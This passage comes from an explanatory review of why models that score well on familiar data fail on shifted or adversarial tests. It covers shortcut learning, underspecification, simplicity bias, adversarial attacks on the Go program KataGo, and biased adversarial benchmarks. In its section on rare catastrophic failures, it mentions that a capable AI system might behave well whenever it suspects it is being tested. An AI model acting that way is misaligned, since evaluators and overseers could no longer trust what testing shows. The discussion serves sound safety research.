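However, Li proves that when the intended cue is always right (Z = Y) and the shortcut's training correlation lies between 0 and 1, the same penalised method gives the shortcut some weight, but less than it gives the intended cue. The model therefore makes no errors on any source, even one where the shortcut always indicates the wrong label.

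To see why, consider the score that the model gives to the right answer. It is u = w_Z + w_S when the cues agree and v = w_Z − w_S when they disagree. The quantity to be minimised splits into a separate part for each:

- for u: ((1 + ρ)/2) · log(1 + e^(−u)) + (λ/4)·u²
- for v: ((1 − ρ)/2) · log(1 + e^(−v)) + (λ/4)·v²

Each part has its minimum at a positive value, so the model gets both kinds of item right. Items on which the cues agree are more common, so the best u is larger than the best v. The shortcut's weight, w_S, equals (u − v)/2, so it is positive.

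For example, with ρ at 0.80 and λ at 0.1, the solution is a weight of about 1.36 for the intended cue and 0.69 for the shortcut. The model assigns the right answer a probability of about 89% when the cues agree and 66% when they disagree, so the shortcut affects its confidence but its accuracy stays at 100%.

The ERM explanation therefore depends heavily on whether the intended cue is an imperfect predictor of the label in training. It is often doubtful that the tasks themselves make the cue imperfect. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS, so the grammar of those sentences almost completely determines the answers. But a network has to work out from the words who did what to whom, and its internal version of that cue may be unreliable at a stage of training when word overlap already predicts the label well.

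Label errors also weaken the intended cue. People score about 92% on MNLI, an accuracy that would correspond to a strength of only 0.84 in a two-label task. A shortcut that captured the labellers' habits could in principle be stronger.

Li's model can't show which of these conditions holds for a real network, because it has two binary cues with independent errors and a linear rule for combining them. Li presents the accompanying simulations as checks on the theorems and doesn't claim that they describe benchmarks.

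### Shortcuts in datasets and on leaderboards

Geirhos and colleagues made the best-known general case that shortcuts are the common cause of many neural network failures. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays well at several hospitals but surprisingly badly at new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Using the hospital as a cue therefore lowered the average loss on the training data, but it didn't help with scans from new hospitals.

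They also argue that larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, so a photo collection a hundred times larger will still mostly show cows on grass. This is consistent with Li's result about sample size if the additional data come from the same kind of source.

The simplest experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, however, shows that minimising the average loss only partly explains shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. A rule based on shape and a rule based on position both fit the training pictures perfectly, so the average loss favours neither (a case of underspecification). Geirhos and colleagues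 note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, could not have taken this shortcut. They list four influences on what a network learns: its architecture, its training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. For example, they write that the usual classification loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

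Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, focuses on how models are tested. To build datasets for natural language inference, researchers asked paid workers to write a sentence that contradicts a given one. Many workers simply inserted "not". They had less reason to use the word when writing an entailed sentence, so "not" came to predict the label "contradiction". A pattern like this, which comes from how people wrote the dataset, is called an annotation artefact. A model that relies on it will wrongly label "The man is awake" and "The man is not sleeping" as a contradiction. A random split puts the same artefact into the test set, so the shortcut raises the model's test score too.

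Linzen's main concern is how researchers choose between models. Leaderboards rank systems by their average score on IID test sets, and researchers develop whatever ranks highest. Training already selects the function with the lowest average loss, and researchers then select the architectures and training recipes that give the lowest average loss on the same distributions. In 2020 the leading system on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, scored 88.9%, against 89.8% for untrained human annotators. Linzen points out that this comparison is arguably unfair to the humans, because the models had first seen hundreds of thousands of examples of the dataset's quirks.

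He proposes normative evaluation, in which experts write controlled tests of how a model ought to behave. Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets fit this description. He distinguishes it from adversarial evaluation, which usually starts with one trained model and looks for its weaknesses, as Jia and Liang's search does.

The HANS results in the last section support this view more strongly than the film-review results do. On HANS, McCoy and colleagues found the split between successes and failures expected of a model that relies on a shortcut. On the film reviews, a model that ignored the experts' edits would have got nearly every label-changing edit wrong, but the model that Gardner and colleagues tested got 84.2% of the edited reviews right. If it relied on shortcuts, it did so only for some reviews, or used them alongside other cues. Li's theorem about the perfect cue describes a model that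 relies partly on a shortcut, though that model makes no errors.

### Failures too rare to sample

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI apply the same argument to much lower failure rates. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2018 that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough for powerful systems, because a single failure on an unusual input could do irreversible damage. He considered the difficulty of controlling worst-case behaviour one of the most likely reasons that systems built with current methods might prove impossible to make safe.

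The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets the problem out formally. Let M be an AI engineering assistant, M(x) the action it suggests for a project x, and C a detector that outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm. The quantity of interest is the probability

P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), for x drawn from some distribution D.

Suppose this probability is one in a billion. Developers could make the penalty for a catastrophe large enough to matter to the expected loss, but they minimise the average loss over n training items instead. If none of these items triggers a catastrophe, the size of the penalty has no effect on the result.

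Ordinary testing can also miss rare failures. If a million randomly drawn test inputs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

The Alignment Research Center gives several reasons why searching for bad inputs and training on them may not be enough. Users may try inputs that the developers never considered, or search harder than the developers did. A sufficiently capable system might also behave well whenever it suspects that it is being tested. Christiano illustrated the first problem with a hypothetical search in which each further failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, so some failures will remain however long the developers search.

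The center hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by studying the network's internal structure, without finding an example. Suppose a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active together, and each was active on one input in 100. If the features were independent, the estimate would be 10⁻⁴⁰, far too low to measure by sampling. In the center's experiments up to that point, such methods had not beaten a standard sampling technique.

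An estimate of this kind would address the worst case but not distribution shift. The center acknowledges that a probability calculated for D might provide little information about the inputs a system receives in use.

Contrast tests measure failures that are far more common than catastrophic ones. The models in the last section failed on 14% to 86% of the edited items, depending on the task and the scoring, and anyone could find these failures by writing a few dozen edits. Those results do not show how often a system with a good average score will fail catastrophically.

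### Go programs that train against themselves

If the gap came only from fitting a fixed IID sample, a system that generates its own training data should be able to avoid it. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, is a test case because it learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions match the search results and its estimates match the game outcomes. As the program improves, the games it learns from change too.

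There was some reason to expect self-play to produce a robust player. If the program has a weakness that it can exploit when playing against itself, it will lose games because of it, and training should then remove the weakness. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by freezing KataGo and training opponents solely to beat it. The opponents could query KataGo's network during training but could not see its weights. The first one learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

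The researchers then patched KataGo to prevent premature passes and trained a second opponent. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It still won 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions ("visits") per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against an unpatched KataGo using ten million visits per move, it won 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

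This opponent loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges one kind of position. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring of stones.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine handicap stones, an enormous head start. Against ordinary play, KataGo is so strong that the best professionals need a head start. 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest player, became the first to beat it in an official game in July 2026, with a two-stone handicap in his favour.

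Both mismatches are present here. Large rings are unusual in self-play, so the opponent takes KataGo outside its usual distribution, and the opponent is trained to find whatever does KataGo the most damage. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, guessed that large rings that can still be captured arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about later attempts to defend KataGo, he wrote that they are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well. This is the same problem as in the earlier 1% example, but with an even rarer case.

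If rarity is the cause, adding more rings to the training games should help. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and the attacker started winning again.

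*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence.

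| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added ring positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Added ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added ring positions, December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
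| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. More search also helped. *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But none of the defences stopped every new attack, and nearly all the successful attacks used some form of ring.

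The transformer experiment tested whether convolution causes Go programs to misjudge groups that form a closed ring. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points on the board, layer by layer. Wu suggested that it might learn to count a group's liberties (the adjacent empty points that keep it from being captured) by adding up counts passed from stone to stone. On a closed ring, it could count the same liberties repeatedly as the information travels round, and so overestimate the group's safety. Tseng and colleagues found that the transformer had the same weakness and concluded that convolution is not the cause. They consider self-play a likely remaining candidate, because playing only against an equal opponent that reasons the same way gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

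Self-play can't be the whole cause either, because a network trained on a fixed collection of human games was also vulnerable. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. On 24 recorded games of the original ring attack, the purely convolutional network had an attack probability of 70.44%, compared with 23.91% for a network that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. The lower figure is encouraging, but it was measured on an old attack, and KataGo's defences also worked against old attacks.

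The Go example therefore rules out a narrow version of the ERM explanation, in which the cause is training on a fixed IID sample. A broader version is still possible, because KataGo's training also minimises an average loss over positions from its own games, and rare positions have little influence on that average.

The failed defences are harder to explain this way. Wu points out that ring positions come in a vast number of varieties, depending on the ring's size, its contents and how many liberties each group has. Each variety remains rare even after thousands of others have entered the training data. But people can explain the danger to a novice, who can then defend against all of them. The average loss explains why training did so little about rings at first, but not why networks that later trained on some rings failed to apply what they had learned to the others.

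## The view that the data leave the choice of rule open

The second explanation of the gap starts from cases where different rules fit the training data equally well. Since these rules have the same average loss, something else must determine which one the model learns. For example, a rule that handled every ring of stones correctly would presumably have fitted KataGo's later training games just as well as the rule it learned.

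D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that underspecification is common in practice. The model that training produces can then depend on arbitrary details, such as a network's random initial weights.

They contrast this with structural failure, in which the best possible model on the training distribution has to use the shortcut. One of their examples is a network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs and relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor may mark a lesion because of information not in the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink would be less accurate on the training distribution. Li's example of a shortcut that is right more often than the intended cue is also a case of structural failure.

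Epidemic forecasting gives a simple example of underspecification. The standard model has a transmission rate β and an average length of infection D. While almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this difference. If it is 0.1 per day, the early data fit both infections that last 10 days with β = 0.2 and infections that last 2 days with β = 0.6. But about 15% of the population is ill at the peak in the first scenario, compared with about 1.5% in the second. In simulations, D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting program happened to start.

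The two explanations make different predictions about repeated training. If the training distribution rewards the shortcut, every run should learn it and fail in the same way. If several rules fit the training data equally well, runs that differ only by chance should have similar IID scores but different scores on difficult tests.

### One model, trained a hundred times

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tried this by training BERT on MNLI 100 times, each time starting from the same general-purpose model. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label. The table shows the runs' accuracy on MNLI and on the half of HANS where the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

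| Test items | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, word-overlap rule wrong | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| HANS, unbroken-stretch rule wrong | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| HANS, complete-unit rule wrong | 3 | 24 | 13 |

The spread was even wider on some sentence structures. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. On MNLI, by contrast, the runs had similar overall accuracy, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average.

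D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT. They also redid the initial training on general text five times, then trained each of the five versions on MNLI 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would not have helped on HANS. Doing well on one difficult test also did not usually go with doing well on another.

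Small differences in IID score between runs can be mostly noise. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers trained the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The runs in the top 15% on one held-out set were only 0.09% better than average on another.

The good and bad runs on HANS seem to have learned different things. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low loss connects their weights. This produced essentially the same two groups as sorting the models by their scores on the word-overlap items. The models that did better on those items lie in a different low-loss region from those that treat a sentence as a bag of words.

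These results show that MNLI does not determine how a model performs on HANS, but they do not show that a model is equally likely to learn each rule. Even the best of the 100 runs scored only 55% on the word-overlap items, barely above guessing, and no run exceeded 24% on the items for the other two shortcuts. On items with a passive premise, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor", the best run scored 4%. The word-overlap score was about 56 points below the MNLI score in the average run and about 29 points below it in the best. Random variation can explain the differences between runs, but not the tendency towards the shortcut that they all shared to some extent.

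Image models show the same pattern more strongly. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with different random seeds. The models' accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 20 times larger. However, accuracy on those versions averaged 19.7%, so practically all the models dropped by about 56 points.

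D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed produces only a small part of the set of tied models. Varying other choices, such as the optimiser or the learning rate, might produce models that differ much more. The experiments therefore give a lower limit on underspecification, and some of the drop that all 50 networks share may still be avoidable.

Chance variation may matter more when an adversary targets one model. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network whose first layer is random and whose second layer is trained. Two such networks with different random layers have the same IID error but compute very different functions. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to raise one network's error, roughly tripled that error and hardly affected the other network. This resembles Jia and Liang's result that ten-word strings chosen to fool one reading model were much less effective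 against others.

### A preference for simple rules

A tendency shared across training runs must have a cause common to all of them. The most common proposal is simplicity bias, neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules over complicated ones that fit the data equally well.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which a simple feature and one or more complex features each predict the label perfectly. In one, each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either part is enough to determine the label. After training networks on these datasets, the researchers shuffled only one kind of feature among the test items, so that it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the complex features left the networks' score at 1.00, which is perfect, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to about 0.5,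 which is equivalent to guessing. Networks of several architectures had made no use of the complex features.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later rigorously defined this bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer. They note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because "features" are hard to define in ordinary data.

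Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, explain why such a preference can be useful on IID data and harmful elsewhere. They measure the simplicity of a rule by the number of bits needed to write it down, and study an idealised learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with all n training items. If that rule takes L bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on fresh items from the same distribution is at most

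( L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

There are few short rules, so a bad one is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. For example, a rule of 1,000 bits that fits 100,000 items has an error of at most about 0.7%, with 99% confidence. Shorter rules get a better guarantee whether or not they are the rules people intended.

Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that is shorter than the intended one and agrees with it on every training input. Suppose the task is to accept strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training strings have at most four characters. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so the rule "accept only 01 and 0011" fits all the training data. This rule can take fewer bits to write down than one that compares the two halves of a string, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

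They also tested actual networks on nested arithmetic such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with answers from 0 to 9. One network was given all the working so far before it wrote each step. Another with the same architecture was given only the current subproblem and the answers to any smaller ones. Both were almost perfect on problems with up to 595 tokens (small units of text) of working, the maximum in training. On problems with 25% to 50% more working than that, the first network scored 24.5% and the second 99.3%. When the working was more than twice the training maximum, the first network did no better than guessing.

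Yang and colleagues prove that a network that reads everything can implement the local rule without being much larger, so a lack of capacity probably isn't the explanation. Such a network could instead learn to copy a number from elsewhere in the working that happened to match the answer in training. Length may also have contributed to the collapse. The second network had to read much shorter texts, and its accuracy fell to 76.4% on the longest problems, where some subproblems were longer than those in training.

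Simplicity would explain why the BERT runs tend toward the same rule, since checking for shared words is simpler than working out who did what to whom. It is less clear how to measure how simple a rule is for BERT without looking at which rule BERT learned, and without an independent measure the explanation risks being circular.

### Two ways to lean on an unnecessary shortcut

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) identified two mechanisms that can make a model rely on a shortcut even when it is no simpler than the intended feature. They deliberately chose easy tasks, in which the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and a linear rule can use it, while the shortcut is right only most of the time. A typical case is telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.

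Their baseline is a dataset with four kinds of point. The intended feature is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the background is also +1 or −1. They consider the max-margin classifier, which uses the smallest weights that put every training point on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. Standard training of a linear model approaches this classifier if it runs long enough. On this dataset, the classifier gives the background no weight, even if 99% of cows are on grass. A strong correlation alone is therefore not enough to make the classifier use the background.

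The first mechanism, geometric skew, appears once the animals vary, with some easy to classify by shape and others close to the dividing line. A large group is likely to include more of these difficult cases than a small one. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that this is why, in their observations, a classifier needed larger weights to separate more images.

For example, let d be an animal's distance from the dividing line, judged by shape alone. Suppose the most difficult cow on grass has d = 1 and the most difficult of the few cows on sand has d = 5, with camels the other way round. Let a typical background count as +2 and an atypical one as −2. With weight w on shape and s on background, the classifier needs

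w + 2s ≥ 1 and 5w − 2s ≥ 1.

A classifier that uses only shape, with w = 1 and s = 0, satisfies both conditions. But w = s = 1/3 also satisfies them, and the sum of the squared weights is 2/9 instead of 1, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. It classifies every training animal correctly, but at test time it gives a cow with d = 1 on sand a negative score, 1/3 − 2/3, and labels it a camel.

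Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the atypical group by the intended feature, divided by the size needed to separate all the data that way. If the background counts as ±1, its weight s satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1.

When atypical items are very rare, r is close to 0 and the first inequality pushes s towards 1 or higher. Changing the background then reduces the margin by 2s, enough to turn a margin of 1 negative. When there is no correlation, r is close to 1 and the second inequality forces s towards 0.

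The second mechanism, statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. It affects even the four-point dataset. Suppose a share p of the animals has the typical background. The first training step changes the weights on shape and background in the ratio 1 to 2p − 1, so if p is 0.9, the background weight changes 0.8 times as much as the shape weight. Later steps correct this mistake slowly, because the updates shrink along with the loss on correctly classified items. The background's weight relative to that of shape falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires roughly squaring the training time.

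To isolate the second mechanism, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced image dataset and then duplicated the items that agree with the shortcut until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they leave the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on the balanced data, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

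The two mechanisms help connect Li's result about perfect cues with real failures. On the four points, the trained model gives the background some weight but makes no mistakes, as we would expect from Li's theorem. When the animals vary, the same kind of reliance on the background is enough to cause errors.

Some evidence indicates that trained networks treat exceptions separately, as the geometric argument suggests. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applied a fixed disturbance to the training inputs of fully trained networks. The networks' answers changed far more often on items that contradict the shortcut than on items that agree with it. Kumar interprets this to mean that the network uses a shared rule for the majority and fits the exceptions one by one.

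### Whether a smaller gap has a price

The main practical difference between the two explanations is whether the gap can shrink without lowering the IID score. If several rules score equally well on IID data, a researcher can replace a model that uses a shortcut with one that doesn't and keep the same score. But if the best model on IID data has to use the shortcut, removing it lowers the score. In Li's example, switching to the intended cue lowers the score on the training distribution by 12.5 points.

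D'Amour and colleagues expect no trade-off when underspecification is the main problem, and report a preliminary example. Their network for predicting kidney injury in hospital patients relied partly on the time of day when staff ordered tests, which depends on hospital routine. A version without the time of day as an input did equally well on IID data.

Evidence from many models seems at first to support them. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on several image tasks and tested each on the original distribution and on shifted ones. Models with higher IID accuracy almost always had higher shifted accuracy. When the two accuracies were plotted on scales stretched near 0% and 100%, the points lay close to a straight line. IID accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy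 on a remake of the ImageNet test set and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years. Training for longer, using more data or changing the settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

They offer a simple case in which such a line must appear. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves the clouds in a random direction. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. The accuracy of a linear classifier is then Φ of a number that depends on how well the classifier lines up with the two clouds, and the shift multiplies this number by α/γ. The random movement has little effect because, in many dimensions, it is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the direction that the classifier uses. Therefore

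Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(IID accuracy).

With α/γ = 0.7, an IID accuracy of 95% corresponds to a shifted accuracy of 87.5%, and 99% corresponds to 94.8%. The gap shrinks as the model improves but doesn't disappear.

The argument fails if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift, and Miller and colleagues say that the relationship can then be far from linear. Their finding is therefore weak evidence about adversarial tests. It does extend to language, since Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found the same linear relationship when testing SQuAD models on new questions about texts from sources other than Wikipedia.

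The line is a problem for both explanations. It shows no sign of a trade-off, but it also leaves little room for ties, since models with the same IID accuracy had nearly the same shifted accuracy. It conflicts with the BERT experiment partly because Miller and colleagues compared models of widely differing quality, while the BERT runs were within about one point of each other on MNLI. A strong trend across good and bad models can hide differences among the best ones. It could also hide a trade-off, because a weak model can improve at using both the intended feature and the shortcut before relying more on one means relying less on the other.

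Miller and colleagues also found clear exceptions. One was Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images and the shifted test set comes from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% IID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on images from the new hospital.

### When better IID scores go with worse shifted scores

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined Camelyon17 more closely. They took ten networks trained from different seeds, froze all but the final layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. For most of the ten networks, further training raised IID accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern became much clearer when they added final layers trained to rely on different features.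 Some of these layers had lower IID accuracy and higher accuracy at the new hospital than any that ordinary training produced.

They found inverse relationships on four of five further datasets. In one, a model sorts abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subject categories, and the training and test papers come from different periods. In another, Waterbirds, a model distinguishes two classes of bird, and the usual background of each class is misleading for some of the test images.

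Teney and colleagues call the cause misspecification, meaning that ERM's goal conflicts with good performance on the shifted data. It is close to what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure. They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift:

- After a mild shift, IID and shifted accuracy rise together.
- After a larger one, models tie on IID data and differ on shifted data (underspecification).
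- After a severe one, IID accuracy rises as shifted accuracy falls (misspecification).
- After an extreme one, no model does well on the shifted data.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the inverse pattern because of how researchers sampled models. Many kept only the models with the best IID score, which removes the models that would reveal a trade-off. Others trained every model for the same length of time or pooled networks with different starting points. When Teney and colleagues applied the last two practices to their own Camelyon17 results, the inverse pattern turned into a vertical line, which looks like underspecification.

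Teney and colleagues show that trade-offs occur in real data, but not that they are unavoidable. On Camelyon17, their ordinarily trained models differ little in IID performance. They also acknowledge that the best systems for that dataset beat all their models on both measures by building in extra knowledge of the task. A trade-off among models of one type trained on the same data can therefore disappear when developers add information.

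More recent work gives reasons to look at subgroups separately. On Waterbirds, Kumar reports that ordinary training produces high average accuracy but only 57.3% on the worst combination of bird and background. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting how well models will do on shifted data, and reports that they failed when the shift changed the mix of subgroups and a strong shortcut linked those subgroups to the label. When the researchers formed subgroups without such a shortcut, the predictions ranked the models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. So the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data seems least reliable where shortcuts are strongest.

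*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found an apparent trade-off in two models that answer questions about pictures, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Researchers trained them further on a mix of ordinary items and items where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. As the share of items with misleading shortcuts grew, both models improved on kinds of shortcut not seen in training but did worse on ordinary items. The models may have needed shortcuts to do well on ordinary items, or they may have done worse because the training mix contained fewer of them.

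Both patterns can occur within a single task. The BERT runs show that a model can gain up to 50 points on HANS's word-overlap items with no loss on MNLI. But Teney and colleagues cite a comparison by Gokhale and colleagues of ways to modify training data for natural language inference. On three test collections with severe shifts, methods with higher IID accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. Gokhale and colleagues also tested question answering, where the shifts were milder, and found that the two rose together.

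## The view that the tests are selected for failure

A model's score on a difficult test depends partly on how the test's makers chose the items, whereas the two explanations so far treat a low score as information about the model. Several well-known tests consist of items that some model got wrong, and a model can do badly on such a test even if it uses no shortcut and makes few mistakes overall.

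### A test made of one model's mistakes

Bowman and Dahl point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that, for any model that makes errors, one could build a benchmark from only the examples it gets wrong, and the model would score zero. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Bowman adds that sufficiently similar models should also score very low, whatever their ability. He concludes that absolute scores on adversarially collected test sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

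Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 items wrong, and researchers build a new test from the 100 items A missed. Both models are 90% accurate on the original items, but A scores 0% on the new test. If B's errors are independent of A's, B gets about 10 of the new items wrong and scores about 90%. If B shares half of A's errors, it scores 50%. A's accuracy therefore drops by 90 points, while B's drops by either about 0 or 40.

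In general, B's score on the new test is

1 − P(B is wrong | A is wrong),

which depends on how far B's errors overlap with A's as well as on how many errors B makes. A third model with an accuracy of only 80%, but with errors independent of A's, would score 80%. It would rank well above a model B that shares half of A's errors.

Models of the same kind can share most of their errors. Two typical runs from McCoy, Min and Linzen's BERT experiment disagree on 6.9% of the MNLI items. If they are equally accurate, the first can be wrong and the second right on at most half of those, or 3.45% of all items. The first run gets 16% of all items wrong, so on a test made of those items the second would score at most about 22% (3.45/16), compared with 33% for random guessing.

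Something similar probably happened in the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, where the adversaries were RoBERTa models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that RoBERTa scored well below chance on those two rounds. Most other models scored near chance, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a later model, did clearly better. RoBERTa's score alone doesn't identify the cause, because a shortcut can also push a model below chance, as happens on HANS.

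Bowman and Dahl worry mainly about the effect on research. A new model can top the leaderboard of an adversarially collected test by making different errors from the adversary, rather than fewer. The test contains no items that would expose the new errors, because the adversary got those items right. A developer could even do this deliberately, for example by training a model only on text that the adversary never saw.

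Selecting items for failure also leaves parts of the task largely untested. If the adversary handles negation well, few items about negation will enter the test, and a later model that handles negation badly will hardly lower its score by doing so. Bowman and Dahl argue that a benchmark should cover the full range of skills a task requires, and that collecting a model's failures works against this.

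In his 2022 talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman called adversarial collection "unfixably broken" as a way of making benchmark test sets. He still considered it promising for collecting training data, analysing model behaviour, and comparing the robustness of a fixed group of models. For benchmarks, he recommended the slower process of deciding which phenomena and kinds of text matter, hiring careful workers to collect a representative sample, and checking every item thoroughly.

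The criticism applies more to the score than to how the items are collected. Bowman and Dahl suggest holding competitions to measure how hard it is to write valid items that fool each system. The rates at which writers fooled the models used to collect Adversarial NLI are close to such a measure. These rates include failed attempts, so they are not zero or 100% by construction, although the writers were still trying to fool the model.

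### Filtering an existing dataset

Adversarial NLI differs from ordinary test sets in more than how its items were selected. Researchers can better isolate the effect of selection by filtering an existing dataset, because filtering adds no new items.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied a filter of this kind called AFLite. It works as follows:

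1. Train a large model on a small part of the dataset (10% in the case of SNLI) and set that part aside. Use the model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining items at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and use it to label the other.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these classifiers that labelled it correctly without having trained on it.
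4. Remove a batch of the most predictable items and repeat, until too few items exceed a chosen score or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

With RoBERTa as the large model, the strictest version of the filter cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of the drop, because a RoBERTa trained on 92,000 randomly chosen items still scored 88.3% on the ordinary test items.

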